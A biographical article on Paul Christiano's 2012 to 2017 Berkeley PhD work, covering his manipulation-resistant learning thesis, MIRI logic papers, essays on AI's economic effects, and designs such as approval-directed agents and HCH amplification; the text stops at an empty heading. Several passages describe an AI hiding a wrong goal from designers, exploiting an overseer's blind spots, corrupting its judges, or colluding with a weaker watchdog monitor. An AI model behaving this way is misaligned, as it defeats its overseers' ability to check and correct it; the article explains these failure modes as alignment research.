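# Paul Christiano's Berkeley PhD years and turn to AI alignment, 2012 to 2017

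## Christiano's route from Berkeley to OpenAI, and his reasons for working on AI

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers or users intend. He is one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a system to score well on a model of human judgments. From 2012 to 2017 he was a PhD student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, under Umesh Vazirani. During that time he also worked on logic with a small research institute nearby, wrote essays on altruism and AI, published designs for AI systems that stay under human direction, and joined OpenAI.

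Christiano arrived at Berkeley with a mathematics degree from MIT and an unusual research record for an undergraduate. In *Publications*, he lists three papers from 2011 and 2012. Two of them, both unrelated to AI, were about maximum flow and quantum money. The first, written with four co-authors, won a best paper award at STOC, a leading theory conference. Maximum flow is the most that can pass from a source to a destination through a network of pipes with limited capacities. The paper's method treats the network as an electrical circuit, computes the current, raises the resistance of overloaded pipes and repeats. This gave a faster way to approximate the maximum flow when the pipes run in both directions. The other paper, with Scott Aaronson, proposed banknotes made of quantum states that anyone can check but no forger can feasibly copy.

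### MIRI and the field in 2012

The institute nearby was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the mathematics of safe advanced AI and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. It had put much of its effort into outreach and was now trying to become a research group. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute asked donors to help raise up to $230,000 and support the change from "a movement-building phase into a research phase".

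The newsletter also reported a workshop that Christiano attended in his first term at Berkeley. The other three participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. The institute held it mostly to find out how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. MIRI (2013) reported that the group had also found a mathematical way for a system to reason about its own probabilities without falling into the classical paradoxes of self-reference, and planned a second workshop for April 2013 with eight more people.

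In August 2015, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million a year each, and counted only a few other small groups. Outsiders had begun to pay attention by 2012. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, GiveWell staff had talked with people from MIRI in 2011, and GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a discussion of MIRI's work the following year.

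### Chronology

The workshop dates below come from MIRI's *Research Workshops*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2012 | Essay formalising a goal for an AI, on his blog Ordinary Ideas |
| 2012 | MIT degree; start of the Berkeley PhD |
| November 2012 | First MIRI workshop |
| From early 2013 | Essays on his blog Rational Altruist |
| September 2013 | MIRI workshop on decision theory |
| December 2013 | MIRI workshop on logic and probability |
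| May 2014 | MIRI workshop for veterans of earlier ones |
| Late 2014 (probably) | Post on approval-directed agents, on Medium |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute grant |
| 2016 | Internship at OpenAI |
| August 2016 | MIRI workshop on machine learning and safety |
| By January 2017 | Full-time post at OpenAI |
| Spring 2017 | PhD thesis, *Manipulation-resistant online learning* |
| November 2017 | Workshop on the overlap between MIRI's research and his own |

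The table omits two workshops because MIRI's attendance lists for them look like copying errors. Christiano was due at the April 2013 workshop, but MIRI's list for it has the same eight names as the July list and doesn't include him. The April 2017 list does include him, but its ten names are the same as November's.

Christiano began posting on Medium before 2016, the year accounts of his work often give. He wrote there about "AI control", his name in these years for alignment, though the phrase has since taken on a narrower meaning. One early post, which seems to date from late 2014, described the approval-directed agent, an AI that takes whatever action its overseer would rate highest. In a follow-up, *Abstract approval-direction*, he wrote that the design's advantages and problems had become much clearer to him "over the last year".

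If that dating is right, Christiano began the posts before he had funding for them. On the front page of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he credited a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 of them in the first round. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, most projects would start by September 2015. Christiano received $50,000, less than a third of the average grant.

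In his proposal, which survives in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), Christiano wanted to study AI systems that act on a prediction of what their operator would have done if asked. He saw this as a middle way between systems that need a person's approval for each decision, which become slow and expensive as they grow more capable, and systems that pursue a goal on their own, which are dangerous if the goal is wrong. He noted that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might need to judge matters too complex for an unaided person.

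He also worked with the researcher Katja Grace on AI Impacts, a project that studied when AI would be able to do almost everything people can do and what would happen then. Together they devised a rough way to compare brains with computers by how fast each moves information, using a benchmark called traversed edges per second. They estimated that the human brain moves information about 30 times as fast as the best supercomputer of the day, and the press reported the estimate in August 2015. The project had little money. MIRI (2017) reported that Open Philanthropy had granted it $32,000.

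Christiano joined OpenAI first as an intern and then full-time. Greg Brockman welcomed him in *Team update*, an undated staff notice, as a Berkeley PhD student who had "written extensively about AI safety". Another *Team update*, from January 2017, when OpenAI had 45 people, listed him among seven former interns who had joined full-time. The internship therefore fell in 2016, and he was on the staff some months before he finished his thesis. In the meantime he kept his Berkeley affiliation, which appears beside his name in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of five research problems about accidents in machine learning that he wrote with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and three others.

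He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In August 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was returning as its executive director. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee, and he became a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years.

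### The arguments in Rational Altruist

On his blog Rational Altruist, Christiano explained what he thought a person who wanted to do good should work on. In the early posts, before he discussed AI, he asked why the future might be good at all, and whether an altruist should give money away now or invest it and give later.

In *The efficiency of modern philanthropy*, Christiano (2013) gave a reason to expect donors to neglect some good projects. Donors want to feel that they have done good and want others to think so, which pushes them towards choices that will look good in retrospect. A project whose results are hard to measure or decades away earns its backers little credit, even if it was the best bet at the time. If he is right, such projects, including research on the long-run effects of AI, get less money than they deserve, and a donor who doesn't mind going without credit can do an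 unusual amount of good by funding them.

The same is true of many bad projects, which is the main difficulty with the argument. Donors learn that they were wrong by looking at results, so funding work whose results nobody can measure avoids the bias but also loses that check. The argument predicts the small budgets of MIRI and similar organisations, but their budgets would also be small if informed people had considered the cause and found it weak. The argument is a reason to look at neglected long-term causes, but not to choose AI over the others.

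A year later, Christiano (2014) made a more specific argument in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*. He observed that who was rich a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world. One reason is that wealth passes to heirs and managers whose values differ a little from their predecessors', so the original owner's wishes lose their influence over many generations. Machines could end this, because an owner could build them to share the owner's values, and they could in turn determine the values of the machines that replace them. The distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI might then become fixed for a very long time. He stressed that he was predicting this outcome, not recommending it.

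The prediction depends on two assumptions that he could not take for granted. The first is that owners keep their property through the transition, although wars, taxes and revolutions have often redistributed property. The second is that owners can give machines the values they choose, which is the alignment problem. If they can't, the values that get locked in may be ones that no one holds.

Christiano took up that possibility in the best known of these essays, *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (Christiano, 2014), which he published on 23 August 2014. Some listings give August 2013, but in the essay he mentions *Humans Need Not Apply*, an internet video released on 13 August 2014. He put the chance of human-level AI within his lifetime at more than one in five and expected it to have three large effects.

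Christiano first argued that AI could make the economy grow much faster. Suppose a year of human research halves the cost of doing some task by machine. Once machines do the research as well, each halving doubles the research that a given budget buys, so the next halving takes six months, the one after it three, and infinitely many fit into a single year (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1). Christiano called this a stereotyped story and expected diminishing returns to end this acceleration, but only far beyond human level. He also argued that an economy of robots that build robots can grow faster than the human population does, and that growth has sped up before. The economy took more than 1,500 years to double around ten thousand years ago, about 150 in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth. He thought this history made much faster growth unsurprising, but he did not think that extending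 the trend gave a reliable forecast, particularly as growth over the latest fifty years had fallen below it.

Second, he predicted that wages would fall, perhaps very far, once machines could do everything as well as people can. He compared workers to horses, which were useful alongside carriages until something replaced them. People would then live mainly on income from their machines. He thought this was the most robust of the three predictions and, like faster growth, probably good for human welfare.

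The third worried him. He argued that human wishes are currently almost the only force that pushes the future in a consistent direction. A company such as PepsiCo has its own goals, but people run it and the law binds it to serve other people. Automated firms might not stay bound this way. He asked the reader to picture seven billion people trying to manage the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers, and then seventy trillion. Machines left to themselves would outnumber and outperform those under close supervision, and the world might drift towards goals that somebody had given a machine because they were easy to specify and useful at the time.

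In a later comment thread, a reader objected to the essay on economic grounds. If growth were about to accelerate, interest rates should rise, yet investors were lending to governments at low rates for thirty years or more. Christiano answered that investors thought an AI boom unlikely, and that markets had no good way of getting the question right, because feedback takes decades and a trader who bets against the consensus ties up money for as long. The reader replied that shares also get most of their value from distant profits, so a market that cannot price the far future cannot price anything. Christiano said that he trusted the relative prices of shares much more than their overall level. He explained how the market could be wrong but gave no evidence that it was. However, the objection bears mostly on the speed and date of the boom, and the worry about values would stand even if investors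 were right about the next thirty years.

That worry has a different weakness, which Christiano partly conceded. It rests on what he called "pretty speculative abstractions", and a society that can write company law can also write laws for automated companies. He agreed that regulation would cost much less here than trying to hold back growth or protect wages, and he thought this was the effect coordination was most likely to prevent. In a podcast interview after his PhD, he explained why technical research was still worth doing. He said that how people and institutions behave probably matters more to the outcome than technical work done in advance, but that changing their behavior by even a tenth would be an enormous project, while increasing technical research by a tenth would take very little.

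### Whether there was a turn

In the same interview Christiano recalled how he had come to AI "many years ago". He started from a utilitarian concern for as many people as possible, reasoned that most of them would live in the future, and asked what could permanently change the course of civilisation. His two answers were extinction and a change in the values of whoever holds power, and AI seemed the most likely cause of the second. This account is retrospective and tidy, but it agrees with the 2014 essays, and his concern has stayed steady since. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he described a world with ten bad employees for every human, much like the seven trillion workers of *Three impacts*, and guessed that alignment failures made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

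Christiano was interested in AI before he published his reasons for working on it. In April 2012, before he started at Berkeley, he wrote the essay formalising a goal for an AI, and that November he spent a week at MIRI. The Rational Altruist posts on AI came later, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that first persuaded him.

His methods did change. At the MIRI workshops he worked on logic and decision theory. From late 2014 he wrote informal designs on Medium, and in 2016 he began publishing on neural networks, starting with a workshop paper with Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine. Christiano's list of publications makes the turn in 2016 look abrupt, because it leaves out the blogs and has no paper on AI safety before that year. He also continued to work on theory, and a paper on quantum randomness that he wrote with Vazirani and others appeared in 2018.

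The other change was that work he had done alongside a theory PhD, with $50,000 of outside support from 2015, became a salaried job at an organisation that was itself trying to build advanced AI. He had already told Open Philanthropy in May 2015 that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that he was highly uncertain about the overall effect, according to its *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015). He also thought that a funder who cared about safety would probably reduce the danger by entering the field, even if some of its money sped the technology up. He was talking about funders, but the same reasoning would apply to a researcher who joined OpenAI.

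## Theorems on manipulated feedback and on self-referential probability

During his PhD at Berkeley, Christiano studied how a learning algorithm can serve honest users when other users lie to it. He also worked with MIRI on how a formal language can describe its own probabilities without contradiction.

### Learning from users who may lie

Christiano's PhD thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), started from the example of an online marketplace that recommends merchants it expects customers to review well. If a dishonest merchant pays for good reviews, the algorithm comes to recommend that merchant, which counts as success by the algorithm's own measure but harms honest customers. Online services usually look for suspicious wording or new accounts and keep their ranking methods secret. Christiano saw no reason to expect these defenses to keep up with manipulators. He wanted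 a guarantee that would hold even against a large, coordinated group who knew exactly how the algorithm worked.

Christiano built on online learning, a setting in which an algorithm makes decisions one after another and sees a loss after each. The usual aim is to keep regret low. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the single candidate strategy, or "expert", that did best in hindsight. According to his *Collaborative prediction with expert advice* (2016), a user who learns alone makes about log M poor predictions before settling on the best of M experts. Users who share a good expert could learn faster by pooling their data, but with standard algorithms a very small fraction of manipulators can spoil the result for everyone.

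In the thesis, each round t belongs to one user, u_t. The algorithm chooses an action a_t, and the user reports the loss ℓ_t(a_t). An unknown set H of users report honestly and the rest may report anything. A low total loss across all users would prove little, because liars could report excellent results that offset real harm to honest people. So Christiano counted only the rounds that belong to H:

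- loss(H) = the sum of ℓ_t(a_t) over rounds in which u_t is in H
- OPT(H) = the lowest total loss that any single expert would have given over those same rounds
- regret for H = loss(H) − OPT(H)

An algorithm is manipulation-resistant if this regret stays small whatever the other users report. Its honest users then do nearly as well as if they had known one another and pooled their data. The proofs hold for every possible set H, not only the honest users, so H could also be a group of people with similar tastes, and the algorithm doesn't have to identify who is lying.

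If the algorithm knew H, it could ignore everyone else. Christiano used "sleeping experts", an existing model in which each expert is awake in some rounds and gives no advice in the others. Standard methods for this model do nearly as well as each expert over the rounds in which that expert is awake. One could therefore make a copy of every expert for every possible set of users, awake only for users in that set. The regret would be acceptable, since it grows with the logarithm of the number of experts, but a service with a thousand users would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ copies of each expert.

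Christiano's solution was to learn, separately for each expert x, when x should be awake. A small learning algorithm outputs a number z_t(x) between 0 and 1, the probability that x is awake in round t. Write r_t(x) for the loss of x minus the loss of the main algorithm, so that r_t(x) is negative when x does better. The small algorithm tries to make the sum of z_t(x)·r_t(x) as low as possible, which means waking x for the users whom x serves well. The proof then needs only two inequalities:

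- Σ z_t(x)·r_t(x) ≤ Σ_H r_t(x) + a small term, because waking x for exactly the users in H is one of the policies that the small algorithm competes with.
- −Σ z_t(x)·r_t(x) ≤ a small term, because no expert can beat the main algorithm by much while awake.

Adding them shows that the regret of H against expert x, −Σ_H r_t(x), is at most a small term. A liar who keeps reporting terrible results for a good expert soon causes that expert to sleep whenever the liar returns, so the lies stop affecting anyone else.

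The simplest version treats each user separately. That wastes information if the service knows who is friends with whom, since honest people probably have mostly honest friends. To use the friendships, the algorithm has to learn about groupings of users, and there are exponentially many. Christiano replaced them with a matrix X, whose entry X_uv stands for the probability that users u and v belong to the same group. For a thousand users, the matrix has a million entries, which is manageable.

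Some matrices are inconsistent, however, such as one in which A and B are always together, B and C are always together, and A and C never are. Christiano excluded this kind of inconsistency by requiring X to be positive semidefinite, meaning that for any weights w on the users, the sum of w_u·X_uv·w_v over all u and v must not be negative. In the example, weights of 1, −1 and 1 give −1, so the matrix fails. The condition still admits some matrices that match no real mixture of groupings, but it rules out enough others to allow learning with low regret, and a computer can search the remaining matrices by semidefinite programming.

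In each round the algorithm picks the matrix with the lowest past loss plus a penalty, called a regulariser, which stops it from overreacting to a few reports. For an ordinary probability distribution the natural penalty uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. X may not correspond to any distribution over groupings, but there is always a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same correlations, and the logarithm of the determinant of X gives its entropy up to constants. When everyone has d friends, the penalty in the thesis's introduction is

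R(X) = −log det(X + I) − (1/d)·Tr(A·X)

where I is the identity matrix and A has a 1 for each pair of friends and a 0 elsewhere. The last term favours putting friends in the same group unless their reports point the other way.

Christiano had published the matrix method at STOC in *Online Local Learning via Semidefinite Programming* (2014). Online local learning means making predictions about pairs of objects whose labels are hidden, such as guessing which of two teams of unknown skill will win. He published the reputation result at the learning theory conference COLT, in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016). He considered users who must accept or refuse each proposed deal, and proved a guarantee that holds even when a large majority of users are malicious. Both papers won best student paper awards, according to Christiano's list of publications.

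Awasthi, Charikar, Lai and colleagues (2015), in *Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning*, tightened the analysis of the matrix method and gave evidence that it would be hard to improve much further. They showed that an efficient method with a substantially better bound could also solve a version of the planted clique problem (finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network), which no known efficient method can do. They also noted that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, the same semidefinite relaxation is already the best efficient method for the offline version of such problems.

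### How much protection the bounds give

In the introduction to his thesis, Christiano put the extra regret per user at about √(kα), where k is the number of decisions each user makes and α is the fraction of users who manipulate. If the service knows the social graph, α_E replaces α, where α_E is the chance that a friendship of someone in H leads to someone outside H. α_E should be much smaller than α, since most people have fewer malicious friends than there are malicious accounts on the internet.

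If α_E is 0.01, then ignoring constants, a user who makes one decision has extra regret of √0.01 = 0.1, where losses range from −1 to 1. Over a hundred decisions, the total extra regret is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, or 0.01 per decision.

The later chapters support the bound without a graph. In them, the total regret for N users is at most about ηT + (αN + log M)/η, where T = Nk is the number of rounds and η is the learning rate, which controls how strongly the algorithm reacts to each report. Setting η = √(α/k) makes each of the two main terms N√(kα), or √(kα) per user, and the log M term adds little per user when there are many users. But the designer has to guess α to choose η, and a bad guess loosens the bound.

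The bound that uses the graph of friendships is weaker than the introduction suggests. The full theorem replaces α_E with α_E + (log d)/d, where d is again the number of friends per user. If each user has a hundred friends, the extra term is about 0.046, and the regret in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.24 for one decision and from 0.01 to 0.024 per decision over a hundred decisions. Users would need around 650 friends each before the extra term fell to 0.01. Christiano thought the logarithm might be avoidable, but he showed that a term of about 1/d is unavoidable. If the network consists of separate clusters and only one member of each cluster ever uses the service, knowing the friendships does not help.

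The guarantee is weaker again for the COLT paper's accept-or-refuse decisions, which are closest to the marketplace example. Even without the extra term, the best choice of η gives regret of about k^(2/3)·α_E^(1/3) per user, which is 0.22 for one decision and 4.6 over a hundred. Christiano's lower bound for this problem grows only with the square root of k, so a better algorithm may exist.

He also found that cooperation is nearly useless when the algorithm sees only the result of the option it chose and each option is its own expert. With a thousand merchants and 500 decisions per user, an adversary can arrange the losses so that some large group does badly, although one merchant would have served that group perfectly throughout. Earlier work by Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg had given better bounds by assuming that all honest users get the same average result from a given merchant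 at a given time. A dishonest merchant can break that assumption by treating customers differently.

The thesis ends with several limits and open problems. For accept-or-refuse decisions, the algorithm solves a semidefinite program at every step, which takes more than quadratic time in the number of users, or over a trillion operations per recommendation for a million users. The total harm grows with the number of manipulators, though not with how much false data each one sends, so an attacker who can open accounts freely can still do great damage. Christiano suggested charging an entry fee and redistributing the money to offset the harm. He also asked for efficient methods that learn only from the result of the chosen option, that carry what they learn about users from one task to another, and that extend to general convex optimisation. It is unclear whether anyone has since solved any of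 these problems.

Christiano's paper with Vazirani is about how an ordinary computer can check that an untrusted quantum device is producing genuinely random numbers.

### A probability function that refers to itself

The work on logic began with an idea that Christiano brought to his first MIRI workshop. That March, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a paper by the workshop's four participants. It became *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which Christiano presented at Harvard in October. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits him with the original idea.

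The paper offers a way around Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, it would contain a liar sentence G that holds exactly when "not G" is true. Logicians usually respond by discussing truth in a separate, stronger language, or by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. The four authors objected that the second approach leaves many useful sentences undefined along with the paradoxes, and they assigned probabilities to sentences instead.

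*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sets out the construction. Start with a function P that assigns a probability to each sentence. P is coherent if there is some weighting of all the possible interpretations of the language (its models) under which P(φ) is the total weight of those where φ is true. Every contradiction then gets probability 0 and every tautology 1. Now add a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities, and require the reflection principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

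if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

A sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < p", for some p above 0 and at most 1, shows how this handles the liar paradox.

- If P(G) were greater than p, reflection would give probability 1 to "P(G) > p". That makes G certainly false, so P(G) would be 0, a contradiction.
- If P(G) were less than p, reflection would give probability 1 to "P(G) < p". That makes G certainly true, so P(G) would be 1, again a contradiction.

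So P(G) is exactly p. This causes no contradiction, because the principle requires certainty only that P(G) lies within intervals around p, however narrow, and never that it equals p. With p = 0.6, the function gives probability 0.6 to "P(G) is below 0.6", 0.4 to "P(G) is not below 0.6", and 1 to "P(G) is between 0.599 and 0.601". If the converse also held, so that certainty about an interval guaranteed that P(G) lay strictly inside it, no such function could exist.

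The remaining step is to show that some P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. For any candidate P′, the proof lists every true statement of the form "a < P′(φ) < b", written with the new symbol P, and collects all the coherent functions that give probability 1 to everything on the list. This collection is never empty, and any weighted average of two members is also a member. The set of all coherent functions is convex and compact, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a P that belongs to its own collection. Such a P gives probability 1 to every true statement of this form about itself, as the reflection principle requires. The proof shows that P exists but gives no way to compute it.

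MIRI wanted the result for AI systems that rewrite their own code. Such a system should be able to trust its successor, but the kind of formal system it would reason in cannot prove its own soundness if it is consistent. An AI built in the obvious way would therefore approve only successors that rely on a weaker mathematical system than its own. One that could at least assign a high probability to its own reliability might avoid the problem.

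The reflection principle is true of P, but P cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the principle, because that would lead to a contradiction. Christiano and Benja Fallenstein later worked with another researcher on a system that would give its own reflection principle some positive probability and grow more confident by repeatedly conditioning on it. Their work led to an impossibility proof, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, which shows that no coherent P satisfying the reflection principle can give any positive probability to the joint statement that P is coherent and that a version of the principle written in P's own language holds. A weaker version of the principle might still work.

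P is also wrong about some of its own values. Take p = 1, so that G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". By the argument above, P(G) is exactly 1, so P gives probability 1 to the false claim that P(G) is below 1. It also gives probability 1 to "P(G) > 0.99", "P(G) > 0.999" and so on, so the gap can only be infinitesimal. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent, reflective P puts all its weight on non-standard models of arithmetic, which include infinitely large numbers. *Definability of truth in probabilistic logic* had concluded that tolerating an infinitesimal error overcomes the liar paradox. That is correct, but the error affects every model to which P gives any weight. In *How to express self-referential probability*, the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore developed a different approach that extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth to probability.

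Christiano also co-wrote two papers on programs that reason about each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) concerns a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The players are programs that can read each other's code, and the simplest of them cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, a theorem by Martin Löb implies that two such programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their code differs. *Reflective Oracles*, with Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, concerns agents that try to predict each other. They use an imaginary device, the oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Where a fixed answer would cause a contradiction, the oracle answers at random, so probability removes the paradox, as it does in the paper on truth. Agents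 with such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

### The connection to alignment

MIRI took up the work on logic because of AI, but it is less clear whether AI safety motivated the thesis. In its abstract, Christiano mentioned "reviews and feedback that are used to define learning systems' objectives". He also wrote that an algorithm misled by paid reviews does something its designer did not intend, which is close to how he described alignment elsewhere. But he discussed marketplaces, ridesharing and recommendations, and did not present the theorems as a contribution to the safety of advanced AI. He compared the state of the field to cryptography before it had proofs of security.

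The rest of the connection is inference. If human judgments define what a system aims for, anyone who corrupts the judgments also corrupts the aim, so a bound on the damage would be useful. But the thesis assumes that an honest user's report reflects what happened to that user. In his 2015 grant proposal, Christiano had worried about decisions too complex for an unaided person to judge. Someone who honestly approves a bad decision belongs to H by the thesis's definition, and the algorithm would treat the mistaken report as correct.

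The bounds also concern total loss over many decisions, each of which can do only limited harm. That suits a marketplace, where a bad purchase costs one customer some money and the algorithm can learn from it. The bounds offer little protection against the permanent loss of human influence that Christiano described in his essays, because a single decision could cause it, with no later rounds to make up the loss.

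## Proposals for AI systems that stay under human direction

Christiano treated honest users' judgments as correct in his thesis, but in his design proposals he looked for a source of judgments good enough to direct a machine more capable than its users. Between 2012 and 2016 he moved from a purely mathematical definition of a goal to a training procedure for neural networks. In both, the system acts on what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone can give.

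### A goal defined by long deliberation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying an AI's goal by reference to what someone would conclude under ideal conditions, instead of writing the goal out. In an April 2012 essay, Christiano tried to make this idea exact. His proposal starts with a mathematical model of a person's brain, placed in an imaginary environment with vast computing power. The simulated person thinks for as long as necessary, perhaps using tools built along the way, and then outputs a number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible. The simulated person can make U depend on real events, for example by using the computers to model the world and score how it turns out.

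Running this simulation would be impossible, but the AI only has to estimate the result and act on its best guess. People can already estimate part of it. For example, almost anyone would very likely still oppose human extinction after a thousand years of reflection. Christiano hoped that an AI as capable as people could reason about the definition at least as well as they can.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) said that his proposal was not an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He thought a precise proposal was useful even if nobody should run it, because critics could say exactly where it failed.

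One reader pointed out that an AI might in practice seize enormous resources to work out U more accurately. Another worried that the AI might influence the simulated person to choose a U that was easy to maximise. A third replied that the simulation should take no input from the AI, though the simulated person might still choose to reason about what the AI would do. Christiano later stressed that someone who spends an immense time in a thought experiment may stop caring about the real world, or come to believe that it is a simulation too.

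### Rating actions instead of outcomes

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano required much less of the imagined person. Evaluating the whole future of the universe would take extreme intelligence, which he considered overkill for the first machines people would build. He instead described an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not actually have to rate the actions, so he can oversee many agents at once.

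A chess program that pursues an outcome plays whatever move is most likely to win. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best, and rejects a winning move if Hugh could not see why it was good. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by whichever of the two is weaker. Christiano suggested raising this limit by giving the imagined Hugh more time, computers and assistants. Hugh could also rate much smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to examine next. A program that made billions of these small decisions well could play far better than Hugh.

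Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to do less harm. If designers give a capable agent a slightly wrong goal, it has a reason to pursue that goal against their wishes and to hide the problem. If they instead model Hugh as too apathetic to rate actions carefully, Arthur behaves half-heartedly and people soon notice. Arthur can also help correct his design, including the choice of overseer, if Hugh would approve of that.

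Some mistakes are still dangerous. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh has to penalise the disaster much more than the delay. If he rated an unnecessary wait 0.995, for instance, waiting would have the higher expected rating and Arthur would stop.

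The main objection is that Arthur may have goals after all. He has to plan and investigate to predict Hugh's ratings well, and an agent that searches for the highest rating may find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. Christiano's answer was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for his own blind spots. But this requires designers to control how the agent thinks, and Christiano doubted that they would be able to if they simply searched for programs that behaved well in tests. He thought this was probably the most important question for further research.

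He gave a more definite procedure in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, which uses two learning systems, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system simply takes it.
2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system takes the action.
3. If B does, a human operator examines the proposal with the help of further agents of the same kind, then scores both A's proposal and B's decision to challenge it.

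A learns to propose what would score well if the operator reviewed it. Christiano emphasised that programmers could write this code immediately, although the learning methods of the time would perform poorly in it. The procedure works only if A can explain its proposals almost as well as it can choose them, the operator and assistants together can judge the explanations, and A cannot corrupt the judging. An earlier version had a less intelligent "watchdog" program that filtered what the operator saw. Christiano removed it after realising that A and B might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, so nobody could safely rely on it being less intelligent. He remarked that this could be a bad omen.

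Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with two similar designs under the name "act-based agents". One imitates what the user would do, and the other learns what the user wants in the short term. All three try to follow the user's preferences about the next action rather than a theory of everything the user values. He argued that a system needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that they don't want it to kill or manipulate them. In his view, a system with a roughly correct model of the user will ask before doing anything drastic, and the answers will improve the model.

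Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI was less optimistic. He thought a system might learn that people approve of whatever maximises some notion of utility, get that notion slightly wrong, and then do something irreversible. Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction of human behaviour, so a competent learner should at least be uncertain about it. Another reader pointed out that this reply works better for a system that acts like a typical person than for one that picks the highest-scoring action from a huge range, since the latter tends to pick actions that its model has misjudged. That seems right, and it makes imitation safer than the other act-based designs, though also less able to exceed the person it copies.

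### HCH and the amplification loop

All act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. By January 2016 Christiano had a precise way to describe a wiser user. In *Humans consulting HCH*, he imagined a person who can question a machine that perfectly imitates that person's answers. The imitated person can also question such a machine, and so on without end. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the whole tree of people. Christiano called it the best precise model he had of a person's enlightened judgment, but also "a pretty problematic model".

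A finite version shows how the tree works. Suppose someone wants to know whether a proposed bridge is safe, and splits the question into three: whether the design is sound, whether the materials are good enough and whether the ground will hold. Three copies of the person each split their part into three again. After four levels of splitting, 81 people at the bottom answer small questions directly and pass their answers up. A single answer has taken

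1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 consultations.

A fifth level would bring the total to 364, and ten levels would bring it to 88,573. Nobody could run such a tree for every decision, so Christiano proposed training a model to give the tree's answer in one step.

The ALBA proposal of 2016 turned this into a loop of amplification and distillation:

1. Start with a weak model that a person can train and check directly.
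2. Amplify it. A person, or the current model in the person's place, splits up hard questions and passes the pieces to many copies of the model. The combined system is slow but more capable than one copy.
3. Distil it. Train a new, fast model to match the combined system, by imitating its answers and by scoring well in its judgment.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

If distillation lost nothing, a second tree of 121 calls to the new model would do the work of 121 × 121 = 14,641 original consultations. In practice each distillation loses something. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, described the loop as two steps forward and one step back. The new model should be stronger than the old one but weaker than the amplified overseer that trains it, so the overseer can still check its work.

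AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, uses a similar loop. It searches many moves ahead from a position, trains a network to predict the result, then searches again with the better network. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei later presented the loop as a training method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method builds up the training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones.

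Another problem with HCH, which a reader noted under Christiano's 2018 repost of *Humans Consulting HCH*, is that many different patterns of answers could satisfy its definition, some of them strange. For example, if every copy of the person would repeat a certain false answer after hearing it from the machine, a machine that always gives that answer imitates the person perfectly. A tree with a fixed number of levels avoids this, because the people at the bottom have nobody to consult.

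### Ordinary machine learning or foundations first

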